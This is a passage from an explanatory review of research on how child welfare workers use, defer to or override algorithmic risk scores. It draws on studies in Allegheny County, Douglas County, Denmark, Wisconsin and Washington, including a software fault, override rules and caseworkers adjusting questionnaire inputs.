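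The same people were interested in help with administration. Six wanted AI to find suitable services, which can take a long time. One example was counselling for an 11-year-old boy affected by domestic abuse, from a service that accepted referrals from his borough. Another worker had built a spreadsheet of local services for the team but had no time to update it. Two practitioners thought automatic transcription could save a great deal of time or supply much-needed data, but two worried that it would miss nonverbal communication and make families less willing to chat.

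Their distrust was also partly about management. Interviewees described systems that fell far short of what had been promised. One recalled a standard child protection system, introduced around 2010, that was designed without social workers and failed. A worker with that experience may reject a new risk model before learning how accurate it is.

### Aversion or doubt about a particular tool

Snow uses "algorithm aversion" for anyone who said the tool had no effect on their decisions. This is broader than the usual meaning, and it groups a practitioner who had seen the tool flag a dead child with one who demanded perfect accuracy.

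Comparing the software with an equally accurate human adviser helps to show whether workers discount a score because it comes from software or because it leaves out something they know. A worker who discounts the score because it leaves out today's call should apply the same discount to the opinion of a retired caseworker who reads only the family's old records.

Most of the objections in Douglas County would apply equally to the retired caseworker, who also would not have heard about the injured child or the recent divorce. Workers there also consulted the tool as instructed and welcomed scores that agreed with them. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to algorithms. They suggest this may be because the tool was new, or because caseworkers tend to have shorter careers and less institutional power than the judges who have resisted such tools elsewhere.

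The Douglas workers may still have weighed the scores poorly. They criticised the model only when it disagreed with them, which looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence that supports an existing view. They might have treated a disagreeing colleague the same way. Nobody in Douglas County compared the two reactions, so we can't tell from the transcripts how averse the workers were to the model.

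Snow's practitioner who wanted 100 percent accuracy is a more likely case of aversion, because few people would demand that of a colleague. Some of Wassall and colleagues' interviewees objected to machines taking part in these decisions at all. Greater accuracy would not resolve that objection, which is partly a moral view about who should decide a family's future. The objection is stronger against software that makes the decision than against software that advises a worker, but the two were not always distinguished in the interviews. The interviewees were also interested in administrative tools, which shows that they objected to a particular use of AI.

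### The Danish tool that scored a two-year-old at 1

Workers are right to doubt a tool if it has the faults they suspect. In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited a tool called Decision Support after obtaining its formula through a freedom of information request. Danish researchers had tested the tool on 208 cases in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring from November 2018 to February 2019.

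The formula used nine facts about a child, including age, recent notifications (the Danish equivalent of referrals), earlier placements and the type of notification. For a child with no recorded history, it reduces to approximately:

Predicted value = −0.035 + 0.0112 × age in years

The developers converted this value into a score from 1 to 10. A newborn got −0.035 and a score of 1, while a 17-year-old whom nobody had ever reported to the authorities got 0.155 and a score of 8. A first notification about a parent's substance abuse added about 0.146, which raised the newborn to 0.111 and a score of 6, still below the teenager's score.

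The reason is partly the outcomes the developers chose. They counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, the child went into care, the authorities received a severe notification or the family received a preventive measure. Severe notifications included crimes committed by the child. Preventive measures can be as mild as a place in a youth club, though the auditors could not establish which measures the developers counted. Danish authorities receive more notifications about teenagers than about younger children, and place more teenagers in care. The model may have been fairly good at predicting what agencies would do but poor at identifying which children were in danger, especially those too young to report abuse.

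In the pilot, social workers gave their own score before seeing the tool's. One gave a 9 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect. The tool gave a 1, and the worker kept the 9. Hansen and colleagues worked out that the tool's score must have been based on age alone, because any recorded notification or intervention would have raised it to at least 2. They did not know the child's actual circumstances, but a score based only on age gave the worker no reason to change the assessment.

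Another worker gave a score of 4 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, then raised it to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. The formula gives a 16-year-old a 10 for a first notification of that kind, even with no earlier history. If the tool's score was based only on age and the type of notification, the worker should have been more sceptical of it.

Across the pilot, workers changed their scores in 21 percent of cases. This seems far more than in Douglas County, but changing a score on a ten-point scale is a smaller step than reversing a decision to investigate. Some of the disagreement came from differences in how the scores were distributed. The developers set the tool's cut-offs so that a tenth of predictions fell on each score, whereas about half of the workers' scores were 5, 6 or 7. The tool and a worker could therefore have ranked every child in the same order and still given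 many of them different scores.

The auditors could not measure how often the tool was wrong, because the developers declined to share their code and evaluation results. They criticised the developers for standardising the data before setting some aside for testing, which let information from the test cases leak into training. That was a mistake, but with about 120,000 notifications it probably changed the results little. The effect of age is a more serious problem, and anyone can check it from the formula.

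In *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) used 195,639 Danish referrals from April 2016 to December 2017 to predict which children the authorities would remove from home. Their best model had an AUC above 0.87. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen removed child above a randomly chosen child who was not removed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But a high AUC for predicting removals doesn't show that the scores would help a worker decide what to do today.

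### How far published accuracy figures can be trusted

The wider research gives workers some grounds for caution. Bull, Kisely and colleagues (2025) reviewed eleven studies of machine learning models for child protection and rated all of them at unclear or high risk of bias, according to the abstract in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026). Only four studies described their models well enough that others could probably reproduce them, and only four considered fairness between groups.

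"Risk of bias" here means the risk that a study's choice of cases, data or analysis distorted its results, which the reviewers judged using a checklist called PROBAST. A high rating means the model may perform worse, or occasionally better, than its developers reported. An unclear rating means the developers left out information needed to judge. Neither rating shows that a model is prejudiced or that its scores are usually wrong.

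The review supports asking a developer for better evidence before relying on a score. It does not support ignoring every score, because it did not compare the models with social workers, whose own forecasts may be worse. The Danish audit also provides little evidence about Douglas County, whose model used far more information and had different faults. For example, the complaint that the score left out the current report was correct in Douglas County but would have been wrong about the Danish tool.

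### Guesses about a model that workers had not been taught

Defenders of the Douglas County tool can reply that workers were often guessing. Their training did not cover the technical details. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials, did not know which records the model used or did not understand what the scores meant. Comparing their explanations with the design of the tool gives a mixed result:

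| Workers' explanation | How the tool worked | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| It missed the injury in this report | It ignored the current report | Correct, and a good reason to investigate despite a low score |
| The parents' criminal records affected the score | It did not use those records | Wrong |
| The reported drinking inflated the score | It ignored the new report but may have used older records | Nobody could tell from the screen |
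| The family already has a social worker | The score forecast removal, whoever was helping the family | A reason to screen out, but not to doubt the forecast |
| A middle score means nothing | An 8 meant a chance of removal below 5 percent | Wrong for an 8 |

*Better Together?* gives the reply some support. In this field experiment, workers clearly understood what went into the algorithm and had useful information of their own. The researchers concluded that workers effectively combined this information with the algorithm's predictions, without following every prediction. But the experiment randomised access to the tool, not knowledge of how it worked, so it can't show how much that understanding contributed.

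Training alone may not be enough. Snow found that people given the same training on the same tool differed greatly in how well they understood it. Listing the main reasons for each score might have helped in Douglas County, because workers could have seen whether alcohol or the absent parent's history had raised the score.

Better teaching would not always make workers follow the software more. The Douglas team that disregarded a score of 8 would have learned that the model predicted a low risk of removal. The Danish worker who raised the teenager's score from 4 to 8 would have learned how much of the tool's score of 10 came from the teenager's age, 16.

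## When workers follow a score, and whether they notice a wrong one

The Douglas County teams often suspected that a score was wrong, but they had no way to check. A software fault in Allegheny County made a partial check possible. Between August 2016 and December 2017, the fault often caused the county's screening tool to show workers a different score from the one its model should have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the intended scores and compared both sets with workers' decisions.

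### What went wrong in Allegheny County

When a referral came in, the tool looked up the family's records in the county's databases. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero, so the model treated families as having less history than they did. Suppose the county had received four earlier referrals about a mother, and her older child had been in foster care. If the queries returned zero for both, the tool might show a score of 9 instead of 16. The worker could still open the county's data system and find the four referrals.

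The researchers reran the model on the proper records. The recalculated scores are also imperfect, because people's roles in a case change. The person the agency identified as the perpetrator on the day of the call may not be the one in the later records. Some mismatches therefore reflect new information, though the researchers think this affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

The researchers left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate and referrals about families already under investigation, because workers had no decision to make. That left 11,802 referrals after the tool's launch. In a longer 2022 version of the study, De-Arteaga and colleagues used a slightly different set of 10,946 referrals and published the counts behind the comparison. The score shown to workers matched the recalculated score exactly on 22 percent of referrals, was too low on 53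 percent, and was too high on 24 percent. Most errors were small, and about 10 percent of referrals were off by more than five points.

The fault also affected the "mandatory screen-in" flag, which triggered the county's rule on supervisor approval for placement scores of 18 or above. The longer version's counts show how often the flag was wrong:

| | Flag shown | Flag not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
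| Flag warranted | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Flag not warranted | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |

Sixty-nine percent of the referrals that should have had a flag did not have one, while only 41 referrals had a flag by mistake. The county's accident therefore provides a lot of evidence about missing flags but very little about mistaken ones.

### What changed when the tool arrived

Workers responded to the tool. In the 2020 paper, the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many referrals as it has staff for. But workers screened in 71 percent of the referrals whose recalculated scores warranted a flag, up from 58 percent before the launch, and they screened in fewer of the low-risk and moderate-risk referrals.

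The rates are higher in the longer version, rising from 65 to 77 percent for referrals that warranted a flag and falling from 61 to 49 percent for the rest. The size of the change is therefore more reliable than the rates. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, before the tool existed. The shift also appeared among workers who had handled at least 500 referrals in each period, so a change of staff doesn't explain it.

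It is less clear how the tool caused the shift. Workers investigated referrals that warranted a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of these referrals still showed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general. In that case, a worker might read the old records more carefully even when the score was too low, so the tool would influence her judgement without her deferring to the score.

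### How often workers followed the wrong scores

Workers investigated 57 percent of the referrals with a mistaken flag, compared with 66 percent of all flagged referrals. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the 57 percent is based on about 41 referrals, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 42 to 72 percent.

The evidence on scores that were too low is much stronger. Among referrals displayed with a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. After the investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the first group, compared with 15 percent of the second. Workers were as likely to investigate a referral that warranted a flag when the placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared.

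Workers corrected much less for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated referrals with these scores about as often as other referrals that showed the same score on the screen.

In the longer version, the researchers used regressions to compare referrals with the same recalculated score, taking account of the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Converted from coefficients to odds, the results are:

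| Error on the screen | Odds that the worker investigated | Odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 1.7 times as high | 2.8 times as high |
| Score too high | 1.2 times as high | 1.2 times as high (may be chance) |
| Score too high, with a mistaken flag | 2.4 times as high (p = 0.02) | 0.3 times as high |

In the last row, workers investigated more of these families and the investigations less often led to anything, which is what over-reliance would look like. But the researchers call this result a hint, because it comes from 41 referrals and they had decided in advance to treat only p-values below 0.01 as significant.

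The first row also needs care, because families whose scores were too low turned out to need services more often than other families with the same recalculated score, so they differed in ways the model didn't capture. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict from the records which scores would be wrong, so the errors were not random. They could not reproduce the fault that caused the errors, so they could not work out which earlier referrals it would have affected or how workers treated such families before the tool was introduced.

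The study also does not show that workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. A worker who read the file, decided to investigate and barely looked at the score would produce the same pattern as one who spotted the mistake. The researchers write that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the model's inputs, which implies that workers did not detect it. The safest conclusion is that workers had enough other information, and gave it enough weight, to avoid being misled by many of the low scores.

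### What the workers could see

Unlike the model, workers had the caller's account, and they could look up the correct history when the tool had lost it. Many had also learned to screen referrals before the tool existed, so they had practice reading the raw records.

Workers could interpret parents' records as well as count them. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an article from the University of Minnesota research lab GroupLens, describes an Allegheny worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker thought a prison term from ten years earlier had nothing to do with the present situation. A statistical model can give old records less weight, but it can't determine how a particular conviction relates to the current call.

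These advantages help only with certain errors. If the county had attached a stranger's criminal record to a father's file, the worker would have seen the same false record that the model used. If the model gave far too much weight to a child's age, as the Danish tool seems to have done, the mistake would affect both the shown score and the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not have detected it by comparing the two, because they treated the recalculated score as correct.

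Some errors are also easier to see than others. For the first four months, the tool showed a score of 0 for newborns, on a scale that starts at 1. Anyone who knew the scale could tell that the 0 was a fault, but they could not tell from the number alone that a 12 should have been a 7.

In the study, workers still investigated high-risk families whose scores were far too low, but too few families had scores that were far too high to show how workers would respond to them. Workers may also find it harder to reject a score that is too high. Old referrals in the file may contradict a score that is too low, but to reject one that is too high, a worker has to notice that the file contains no good reason for it and then trust that nothing is missing from the file.

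The researchers also worry that workers who join after the tool arrives may never learn to screen a referral without a score. Showing them the score's inputs might help them find mistakes, but it might also persuade them that they don't need to check the original records.

### A county with scores only in the morning

Unlike the Allegheny fault, which changed the score, a technical problem in a large county in the western United States left some teams with no score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, a working paper dated January 25, studied the county's tool, which was introduced in December 2021. It closely resembled Douglas County's tool and also left out the current referral.

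Teams of one supervisor and up to three caseworkers met for an hour in the morning or afternoon to discuss up to four referrals. The county's computer system could display the score during the morning sessions but not in the afternoon. If the teams and referrals were otherwise alike, any difference between morning and afternoon decisions would be due to having the score available.

The average score was 11 in both the morning and afternoon sessions, but afternoon teams had more referrals at both ends of the scale, and the mix of callers and allegations differed. Researchers usually handle such differences with a difference-in-differences design, in which they measure how the gap between morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced. This removes any gap that existed before. Haim and Vaithianathan say in their abstract that they used this design, but in their discussion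 of limitations they say it was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating the sessions before the launch. The estimates therefore deserve much less confidence than the abstract suggests.

The authors estimated the effect of having the score available and, separately, the effect of using it. Adding up the coefficients in their fullest models gives these changes in the screen-in rate, in percentage points:

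| Risk category | Score available | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −4 | −2 |
| Low | −4 | −9 |
| Medium | −2 | −9 |
| High | +5 | −4 |
| Very high | +2 | −2 |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool modestly reduced investigations of low-risk referrals and had no effect on higher-risk ones. The second column fits this conclusion fairly well. In the first column, however, the effects on high-risk and very low-risk referrals differ by 8.5 points (standard error 3.2), which suggests that a high score did lead to some extra investigations.

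Whether the score was available is a better measure than whether supervisors opened it, because availability depended on a computer system. Supervisors could choose when to open the score, and they may have done so more often for difficult referrals. The relationship between using the tool and screening in also changes direction with the sample. Among 12,243 observations after the launch, each representing one child on one referral, teams screened in 46 percent when they used the tool and 39 percent when they did not. In the smaller sample of 6,845 used for the regressions, teams screened in a lower share when they used the tool.

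According to the abstract, the tool also shifted families from formal investigations towards a less intrusive, informal assessment. But in the fullest model, families at very low risk were 6 points more likely to get a formal investigation and 8 points less likely to get an informal assessment when teams used the score.

The authors separately tested whether the colours on the screen, which ran from green to red, affected decisions to investigate. The county had not told workers to treat any colour as a recommendation. The authors compared referrals just below and just above each boundary between colours, since these had almost the same predicted risk. Referrals just inside red had more investigations, including more formal ones, than those just inside orange. At the boundary between very low and low risk, referrals in the higher category unexpectedly had fewer investigations. Most of the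 other comparisons showed no effect. With four boundaries and two outcomes, one or two differences could arise by chance.

Supervisors used the tool more over time, but its effect on decisions shrank. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned to rank families as the model does, or may have opened the score out of habit and ignored it. The model may also have become less accurate. An agency that tracked only how often staff opened the score would have missed its shrinking effect on decisions.

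Vaithianathan belongs to the research centre that built Douglas County's tool, so she has an interest in how such tools perform, although the paper openly reports their modest effects. The paper's main weakness is that its text and tables sometimes don't match. For now, it is reasonable evidence that a score with no rule attached changes a few decisions in every hundred, but it doesn't reliably show which ones.

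### Lawyers and judges in invented court cases

In *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, Trail (2024) tested whether a score could affect decisions made after screening. The online experiment used hypothetical cases and included about 250 people in the legal field, none of them caseworkers. Most were lawyers with experience of child welfare or juvenile cases, and only 10 were judges and 13 were law students.

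Every participant read about two possibly neglected boys, 10-year-old Jonas and 5-year-old Carlos. Trail based the stories on Texas cases in which the parties had disagreed about removal. Participants took the role of the judge and rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score and answered the same questions again.

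Participants who saw a high score were more willing to take the child into custody than those who saw a low one, by 0.61 points for Jonas and 0.79 for Carlos. A medium score had about half that effect. High scores also made participants less willing to leave the boys with their mothers, by 0.88 and 0.78 points. Participants' confidence in their answers hardly changed.

The first answer was still the best predictor of the second, so most people adjusted their view without abandoning it. But a shift of less than one point could matter when the judge is close to undecided.

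Trail also argues that even a medium score pushes people towards removal. The reported estimates don't establish this, because they compare the medium score with the low one. The medium score may have made people more cautious, or the low score may have reassured them. A group that answered twice without seeing any score would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

The experiment probably made the score more persuasive than it would be in practice. Participants read that the model was 90 percent accurate, and Trail acknowledges that none of the child welfare models he discusses performs that well. The second round of questions also began with "Given the new predictive risk modeling score", which invited people to use it. Unlike in court, participants could not question a witness or ask how the model worked. The study included only 10 judges, too few to show whether judges respond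 differently from lawyers.

### When deference is more likely

Very high scores seem most likely to change decisions. Trail showed this with random assignment, though only for lawyers reading stories. In Allegheny County, the clearest shift after the launch was among the highest-risk referrals, and in Douglas County, both decisions that changed involved high scores. But Allegheny's highest placement scores also came with a rule about supervisors, so we can't tell from its records how much of the shift came from the number alone. Very low scores seem easier to go against. Allegheny workers still investigated around 30 percent of the referrals with the lowest scores on the screen.

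Workers may plausibly also defer more to a score when they know little else about the family. The Allegheny results fit this idea, since workers resisted wrong scores best when the file could contradict them. None of these studies tested it directly by varying how much information people had. Researchers could do so simply with written cases, by giving some workers the full file and others only a vague report, then showing both groups the same wrong score.

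The idea that people defer more at a late stage of a case has the least support. Trail's participants were considering removal and the Allegheny workers investigation, but the two groups also differed in profession, in what they knew and in whether a real child was involved. People might instead defer less at a late stage, because by the time a case reaches court somebody has visited the home and spoken to the child. Courts may also never see the score. A Pittsburgh lawyer told Trail that Allegheny County's courts and attorneys had been discouraged from asking for it.

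## How agency rules, workload and blame shape the use of scores

In Allegheny County, a rule made it extra work to disagree with the highest scores. A worker there might investigate a family because she believed the forecast or because she wanted to avoid the extra work. The county's records would look the same in either case, so researchers had to observe workers on the job to tell the two reasons apart.

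For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the county's call-screening office over two visits, when the tool had been in use for about five years. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, usually for about 47 minutes each. They also sat with all nine screeners and two of the supervisors as they worked and asked them to think aloud. They saw the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and the supervisors make 14 decisions.

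One screener told researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher was watching, the same screener planned to screen out a referral, then saw a high score and recommended an investigation, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low for the county's rule to apply, so the screener did not have to recommend an investigation.

Kawakami and colleagues identify four influences on how much workers relied on the score: information they had about the family that the model lacked, their beliefs about the tool's abilities, pressure from the organisation, and the mismatch between the score's two-year forecast and their concern with a child's immediate safety. Organisational pressure, unlike the other three, can change a worker's decision without changing their opinion of the score.

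### Allegheny's override rule

Under the county's original rule, referrals with placement scores of 18 or above were "mandatory screen-ins", although a supervisor could override this. By the time Kawakami and colleagues visited, supervisors also had to write down their reasons for overriding. Workers described another protocol that automatically screened in high-risk referrals involving a child under three.

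The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set out a broader rule in a review of research on its tool. As of April 2024, the county had two defaults:

| Protocol | Score | Children's ages | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 18 to 20 | At least one child under 16 in the household | Screen in |
| Low-risk | 1 to 12 | All children 7 or older | Screen out |

Supervisors can override both protocols. Under either protocol, the screener sees the protocol's name instead of the score. In all other cases, the screener sees the score and the software sets no default.

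The low-risk default covers scores of 1 to 12 out of 20, but only for households with no child under 7. If a household with children aged 5 and 9 scores 10, the screener sees the score and has no default. If the household scores 10 again after the younger child turns 7, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" instead of the score, so she can't tell whether it was 1 or 12, and the software selects screen-out.

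When the software's recommendation is the default, a worker who has no opinion and does nothing ends up agreeing with it. Her agreement is therefore weaker evidence that she trusts the software than it would be if she had seen only a score.

Early on, supervisors often used their discretion. The department reports that they overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. De-Arteaga and colleagues' data suggest about a third, but their study left out families already under investigation.

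Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that workers investigated substantially more of the referrals under the high-risk protocol after the county introduced the second version of the model. The county changed other policies and practices at the same time, so the rise could reflect the default, a better model, managers' expectations or all three.

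Override figures from different agencies may not be comparable, because a policy can require a worker to override the software even if she thinks the calculated risk level is right. Ohio's software calculates a family's risk level, which workers can view but not edit. According to Ohio SACWIS's *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, a guide to the state's case management system, a worker can apply a policy override to "Intensive", choose a reason and explain it in writing. Some of these overrides are mandatory.

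### What workers thought managers wanted

Several participants in Kawakami and colleagues' study thought managers did not want them to disagree with the tool "too often". They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins. They did not know whether there was an acceptable rate, but felt that in some months they had exceeded it.

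Some participants said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgement. One described screeners who had no safety concerns about a family but saw "high risk protocol" on the screen and asked whether they had to assign the case. The participant explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

The tool's designers wanted workers to stop and reflect when they wrote an explanation for an override. Workers could also use the explanation to report scores that looked wrong, but they found the writing tedious and often got no reply. When managers did reply, they tended to explain why the score was right. Some workers stopped sending feedback. They also believed they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they no longer expected to change it. The county's records would not show whether workers disagreed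 less because they had given up or because they trusted the tool more.

According to the department's review, screeners always keep their discretion and supervisors regularly override the defaults. This is consistent with the interviews, because people can have discretion and still feel uneasy about using it. Kawakami and colleagues recorded workers' beliefs but did not establish that managers had punished anyone for an override. The county had 23 call screener positions in April 2019, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), so the nine screeners interviewed were a substantial share of the office. But their experience may not be typical of other agencies.

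The override rate is a poor measure of a supervisor's judgement because it doesn't distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. Suppose two supervisors each override 25 of 100 high-risk referrals by screening them out. The first screens out families in custody disputes whose children are safe, and the second screens out children who are in danger. If managers push both override rates down from 25 to 10 percent, the second supervisor misses 15 fewer children in danger, but the first sends caseworkers to 15 more homes unnecessarily.

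### Too little time and too few caseworkers

Allegheny's screeners handled 15,768 referrals in 2017, and each typically took 30 to 60 minutes to process. Supervisors decide much faster, and the two whom Kawakami and colleagues observed made 14 decisions in 90 minutes total, or about one every six minutes. At that pace, explaining an override in writing takes up a noticeable part of the time. One screener usually followed the tool more when "in a hurry". Defaults probably have the most influence when workers are rushed, because accepting one takes no effort.

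In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, if a screening team doesn't finish its referrals within the hour on a busy day, the lead supervisor decides the rest alone. On quieter days, another team can take them.

A shortage of caseworkers can instead lead staff to go against high scores. One Allegheny screener thought the county would need at least 50 percent more caseworkers if screeners followed only the tool. A supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers, who had complained about some of the high-risk families they were sent to investigate. The supervisor found those assignments hard to explain because caseworkers never see the score.

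### What the law requires

Workers sometimes cannot act on a score even if they trust it. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every allegation that meets the state's criteria for a child protective services (CPS) referral, however low the family's score. CPS referrals made up about 18 percent of Allegheny County's referrals after it began using the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which are known as general protective services (GPS) referrals.

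The western county has similar limits. State law requires a formal investigation of some referrals, such as those alleging sexual abuse. Even a team that fully believed a score of 2 could not choose the less intrusive assessment for such a family.

Workers may also believe a high score and still lack legal grounds for an investigation, because the legal test in that county is whether the child is at imminent risk of serious abuse.

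### Fear of blame after a child's death

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies may investigate too many families because missing a child in danger can be fatal and bring bad publicity and political pressure. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) also describe severe criticism of agencies after child abuse tragedies. They warn that a decision-support tool can become "a safe default" for overloaded workers because it relieves them of some accountability.

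Workers who fear blame are probably reluctant to go against a high score but willing to go against a low one. If a worker screens out a child with a score of 19 and the child later dies, the file will show that she dismissed a warning. If she investigates a child with a score of 3 and finds nothing wrong, few people other than the family will complain. A low score could still give some protection to a worker who already wanted to screen the referral out.

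The two changed decisions in Douglas County fit this pattern because both followed high scores. But workers who believed the scores might have done the same. A better test would compare overrides before and after a widely reported death, which none of these researchers did. The pressure that Kawakami and colleagues documented came from managers monitoring the tool, so it does not show how workers respond to such a death.

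### Caseworkers who changed the answers

In Wisconsin, caseworkers could also change the information that went into the software. Saxena and Guha did a two-year ethnography, a study based on prolonged observation, at a private non-profit agency that provided child welfare services for the state. One of them observed 80 team meetings, and they interviewed 20 staff members, most of them experienced.

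State rules required the agency to use a tool based on Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), a questionnaire with 104 items. The designers of CANS meant it to help people communicate about a child's needs and plan care. The Wisconsin tool used the answers to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care from 1 to 5. It also used them to set the rate the state paid foster parents, which was higher for children with greater needs. Caseworkers completed the tool within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and then every six months, using information from the foster parents.

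Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs partly because they thought the usual rate paid to foster parents was too low. Good foster homes were also scarce, and if foster parents gave up, the child would have to move again. Some foster parents negotiated, too. A supervisor described people who had received $1,500 for their previous child and demanded the same for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise the scores without attracting attention.

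The payment rule gave them a reason to do this. If foster parents took a child to therapy and the child's behaviour improved, the next assessment could reduce their pay.

Some of the changes may have made the scores more accurate. One staff member described a child who became seriously ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to leave work each time to care for the child full-time. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores before the illness returned.

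Staff also changed scores when the tool recommended a placement that was unavailable. If it recommended residential care and there were no openings, they changed the scores and sent the child to a group home or foster family that was less able to meet the child's needs. They may have agreed entirely with the original recommendation.

This makes any measure of trust hard to interpret. For example, a caseworker might believe that a child needs level 2 care but enter answers that produce a recommendation for level 4, so that the foster parents get more money. If she then accepts the recommendation, her decision matches the software's advice only because she chose her answers to produce that advice.

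Six months later, a new caseworker meets the child, decides that level 4 is far too high and ignores it. She is objecting to her colleague's answers, and the formula may have worked as intended, but a researcher might call this algorithm aversion. If she instead trusts the recommendation, the child may be sent to therapy they do not need, which Saxena and Guha report happening at the agency. The usual measures of reliance assume that the advice does not come from workers, but this recommendation came from a caseworker's answers.

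Saxena and Guha's evidence shows that staff altered CANS scores and why they thought it necessary, but not what share they altered. A program director objected to calling this gaming. She saw CANS as a policy, and thought staff should "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people".

Workers can influence even a predictive risk model's score to some extent. Since 2018, Allegheny's model has used the types of allegation that screeners select. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if this might raise the score unfairly. Some workers also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. The county told workers little about how the model worked to prevent them from manipulating it, so they learned by experimenting.

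### Washington scores that did not match the notes

Scores can differ from workers' written accounts even when no money is at stake. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a questionnaire that caseworkers completed during an investigation. Caseworkers also wrote notes about the family, and the study used an existing dataset of 2,000 cases in which an earlier team had turned those notes into numerical codes.

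They looked for cases where the notes explicitly described a risk but the caseworker had entered "No Risk" on the questionnaire:

| Risk described in the notes | Share marked "No Risk" on WARM |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 32% |
| Economic hardship | 27% |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25% |
| No basic resources | 23% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 10% |
| Medical evidence of neglect of the child's health | 4% |

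Caseworkers also sometimes rated risk higher than the notes indicated. In 45 percent of cases where the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, caseworkers had rated this item as moderate or higher risk on WARM.

Saxena and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure accuracy, because the same person completed both the questionnaire and the case notes. A caseworker might mark sexual abuse as a high risk on the questionnaire, then write in her notes that the child was no longer in danger because a parent had acted to protect them. She might also write the notes later, after her memory of the case or the family's situation had changed.

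The mismatch still makes WARM scores poor evidence of what caseworkers thought. A caseworker whose decision contradicts the score may be acting consistently with her own notes. Some WARM items also recorded her opinion of the parents, so if she agreed with the overall rating, she was partly agreeing with her own opinion. For example, each one-point increase in the risk rating for a parent's cooperation with the agency multiplied the odds of a high overall risk rating by about 1.5.

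### How agencies introduced their tools

In *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems*, Gibbs, Loper and colleagues (2024) examined two county agencies. Practitioners' views of a screening tool's usefulness depended on their role, communication within the agency, how the agency had introduced the tool, the tool's complexity and the policies around it.

Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) give more detail in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same research. They drew on 26 interviews, seven observations of the tool in use, and 11 focus groups with 39 workers, supervisors, leaders, developers and evaluators. Supervisors opened the score during team meetings, and the team weighed it against the referral and the family's history. Staff, especially supervisors, saw the tool as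 a source of extra information and accountability.

Supervisors may have valued the scores more than caseworkers did because supervisors answer for other people's decisions, and a score gives them something to compare those decisions with. A caseworker in the same meeting only hears a score that someone else has looked up. Practitioners also reported technical problems and had trouble understanding the predictions or using them in a group discussion. Better communication could help with some of these problems, but it would not resolve the conflicts practitioners described between the predictions and the law.

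The Wisconsin agency put much more effort into introducing its own tool, 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients". It tracks aspects of a child's recovery from trauma, such as relationships and the ability to cope with distress. Teams score these together in meetings, and one trained member handles the scoring rules so that the others can concentrate on the discussion. The agency also provided ongoing training and clinical supervision.

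Saxena and Guha found that staff engaged with 7ei much more than with CANS. 7ei was introduced better, but that may not be the only reason, since it is not used to set foster parents' pay or to predict a single outcome. Trust in the tool also had limited effect in some cases, because the district attorney's office might still oppose the children's return over the family's past, even after the parents had completed the recommended work and made their home safe.

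### The case for and against firm defaults

An agency has to decide whether to give workers a score as one piece of information among others or make it the default decision. The main argument for a default is consistency. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, it screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have put in the highest-risk group and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk referrals. Among the highest-risk children, half of those screened in entered foster care within two years, and nine in ten of those screened out were referred again. Only 1 percent of the lowest-risk referrals that the county screened in led to a placement.

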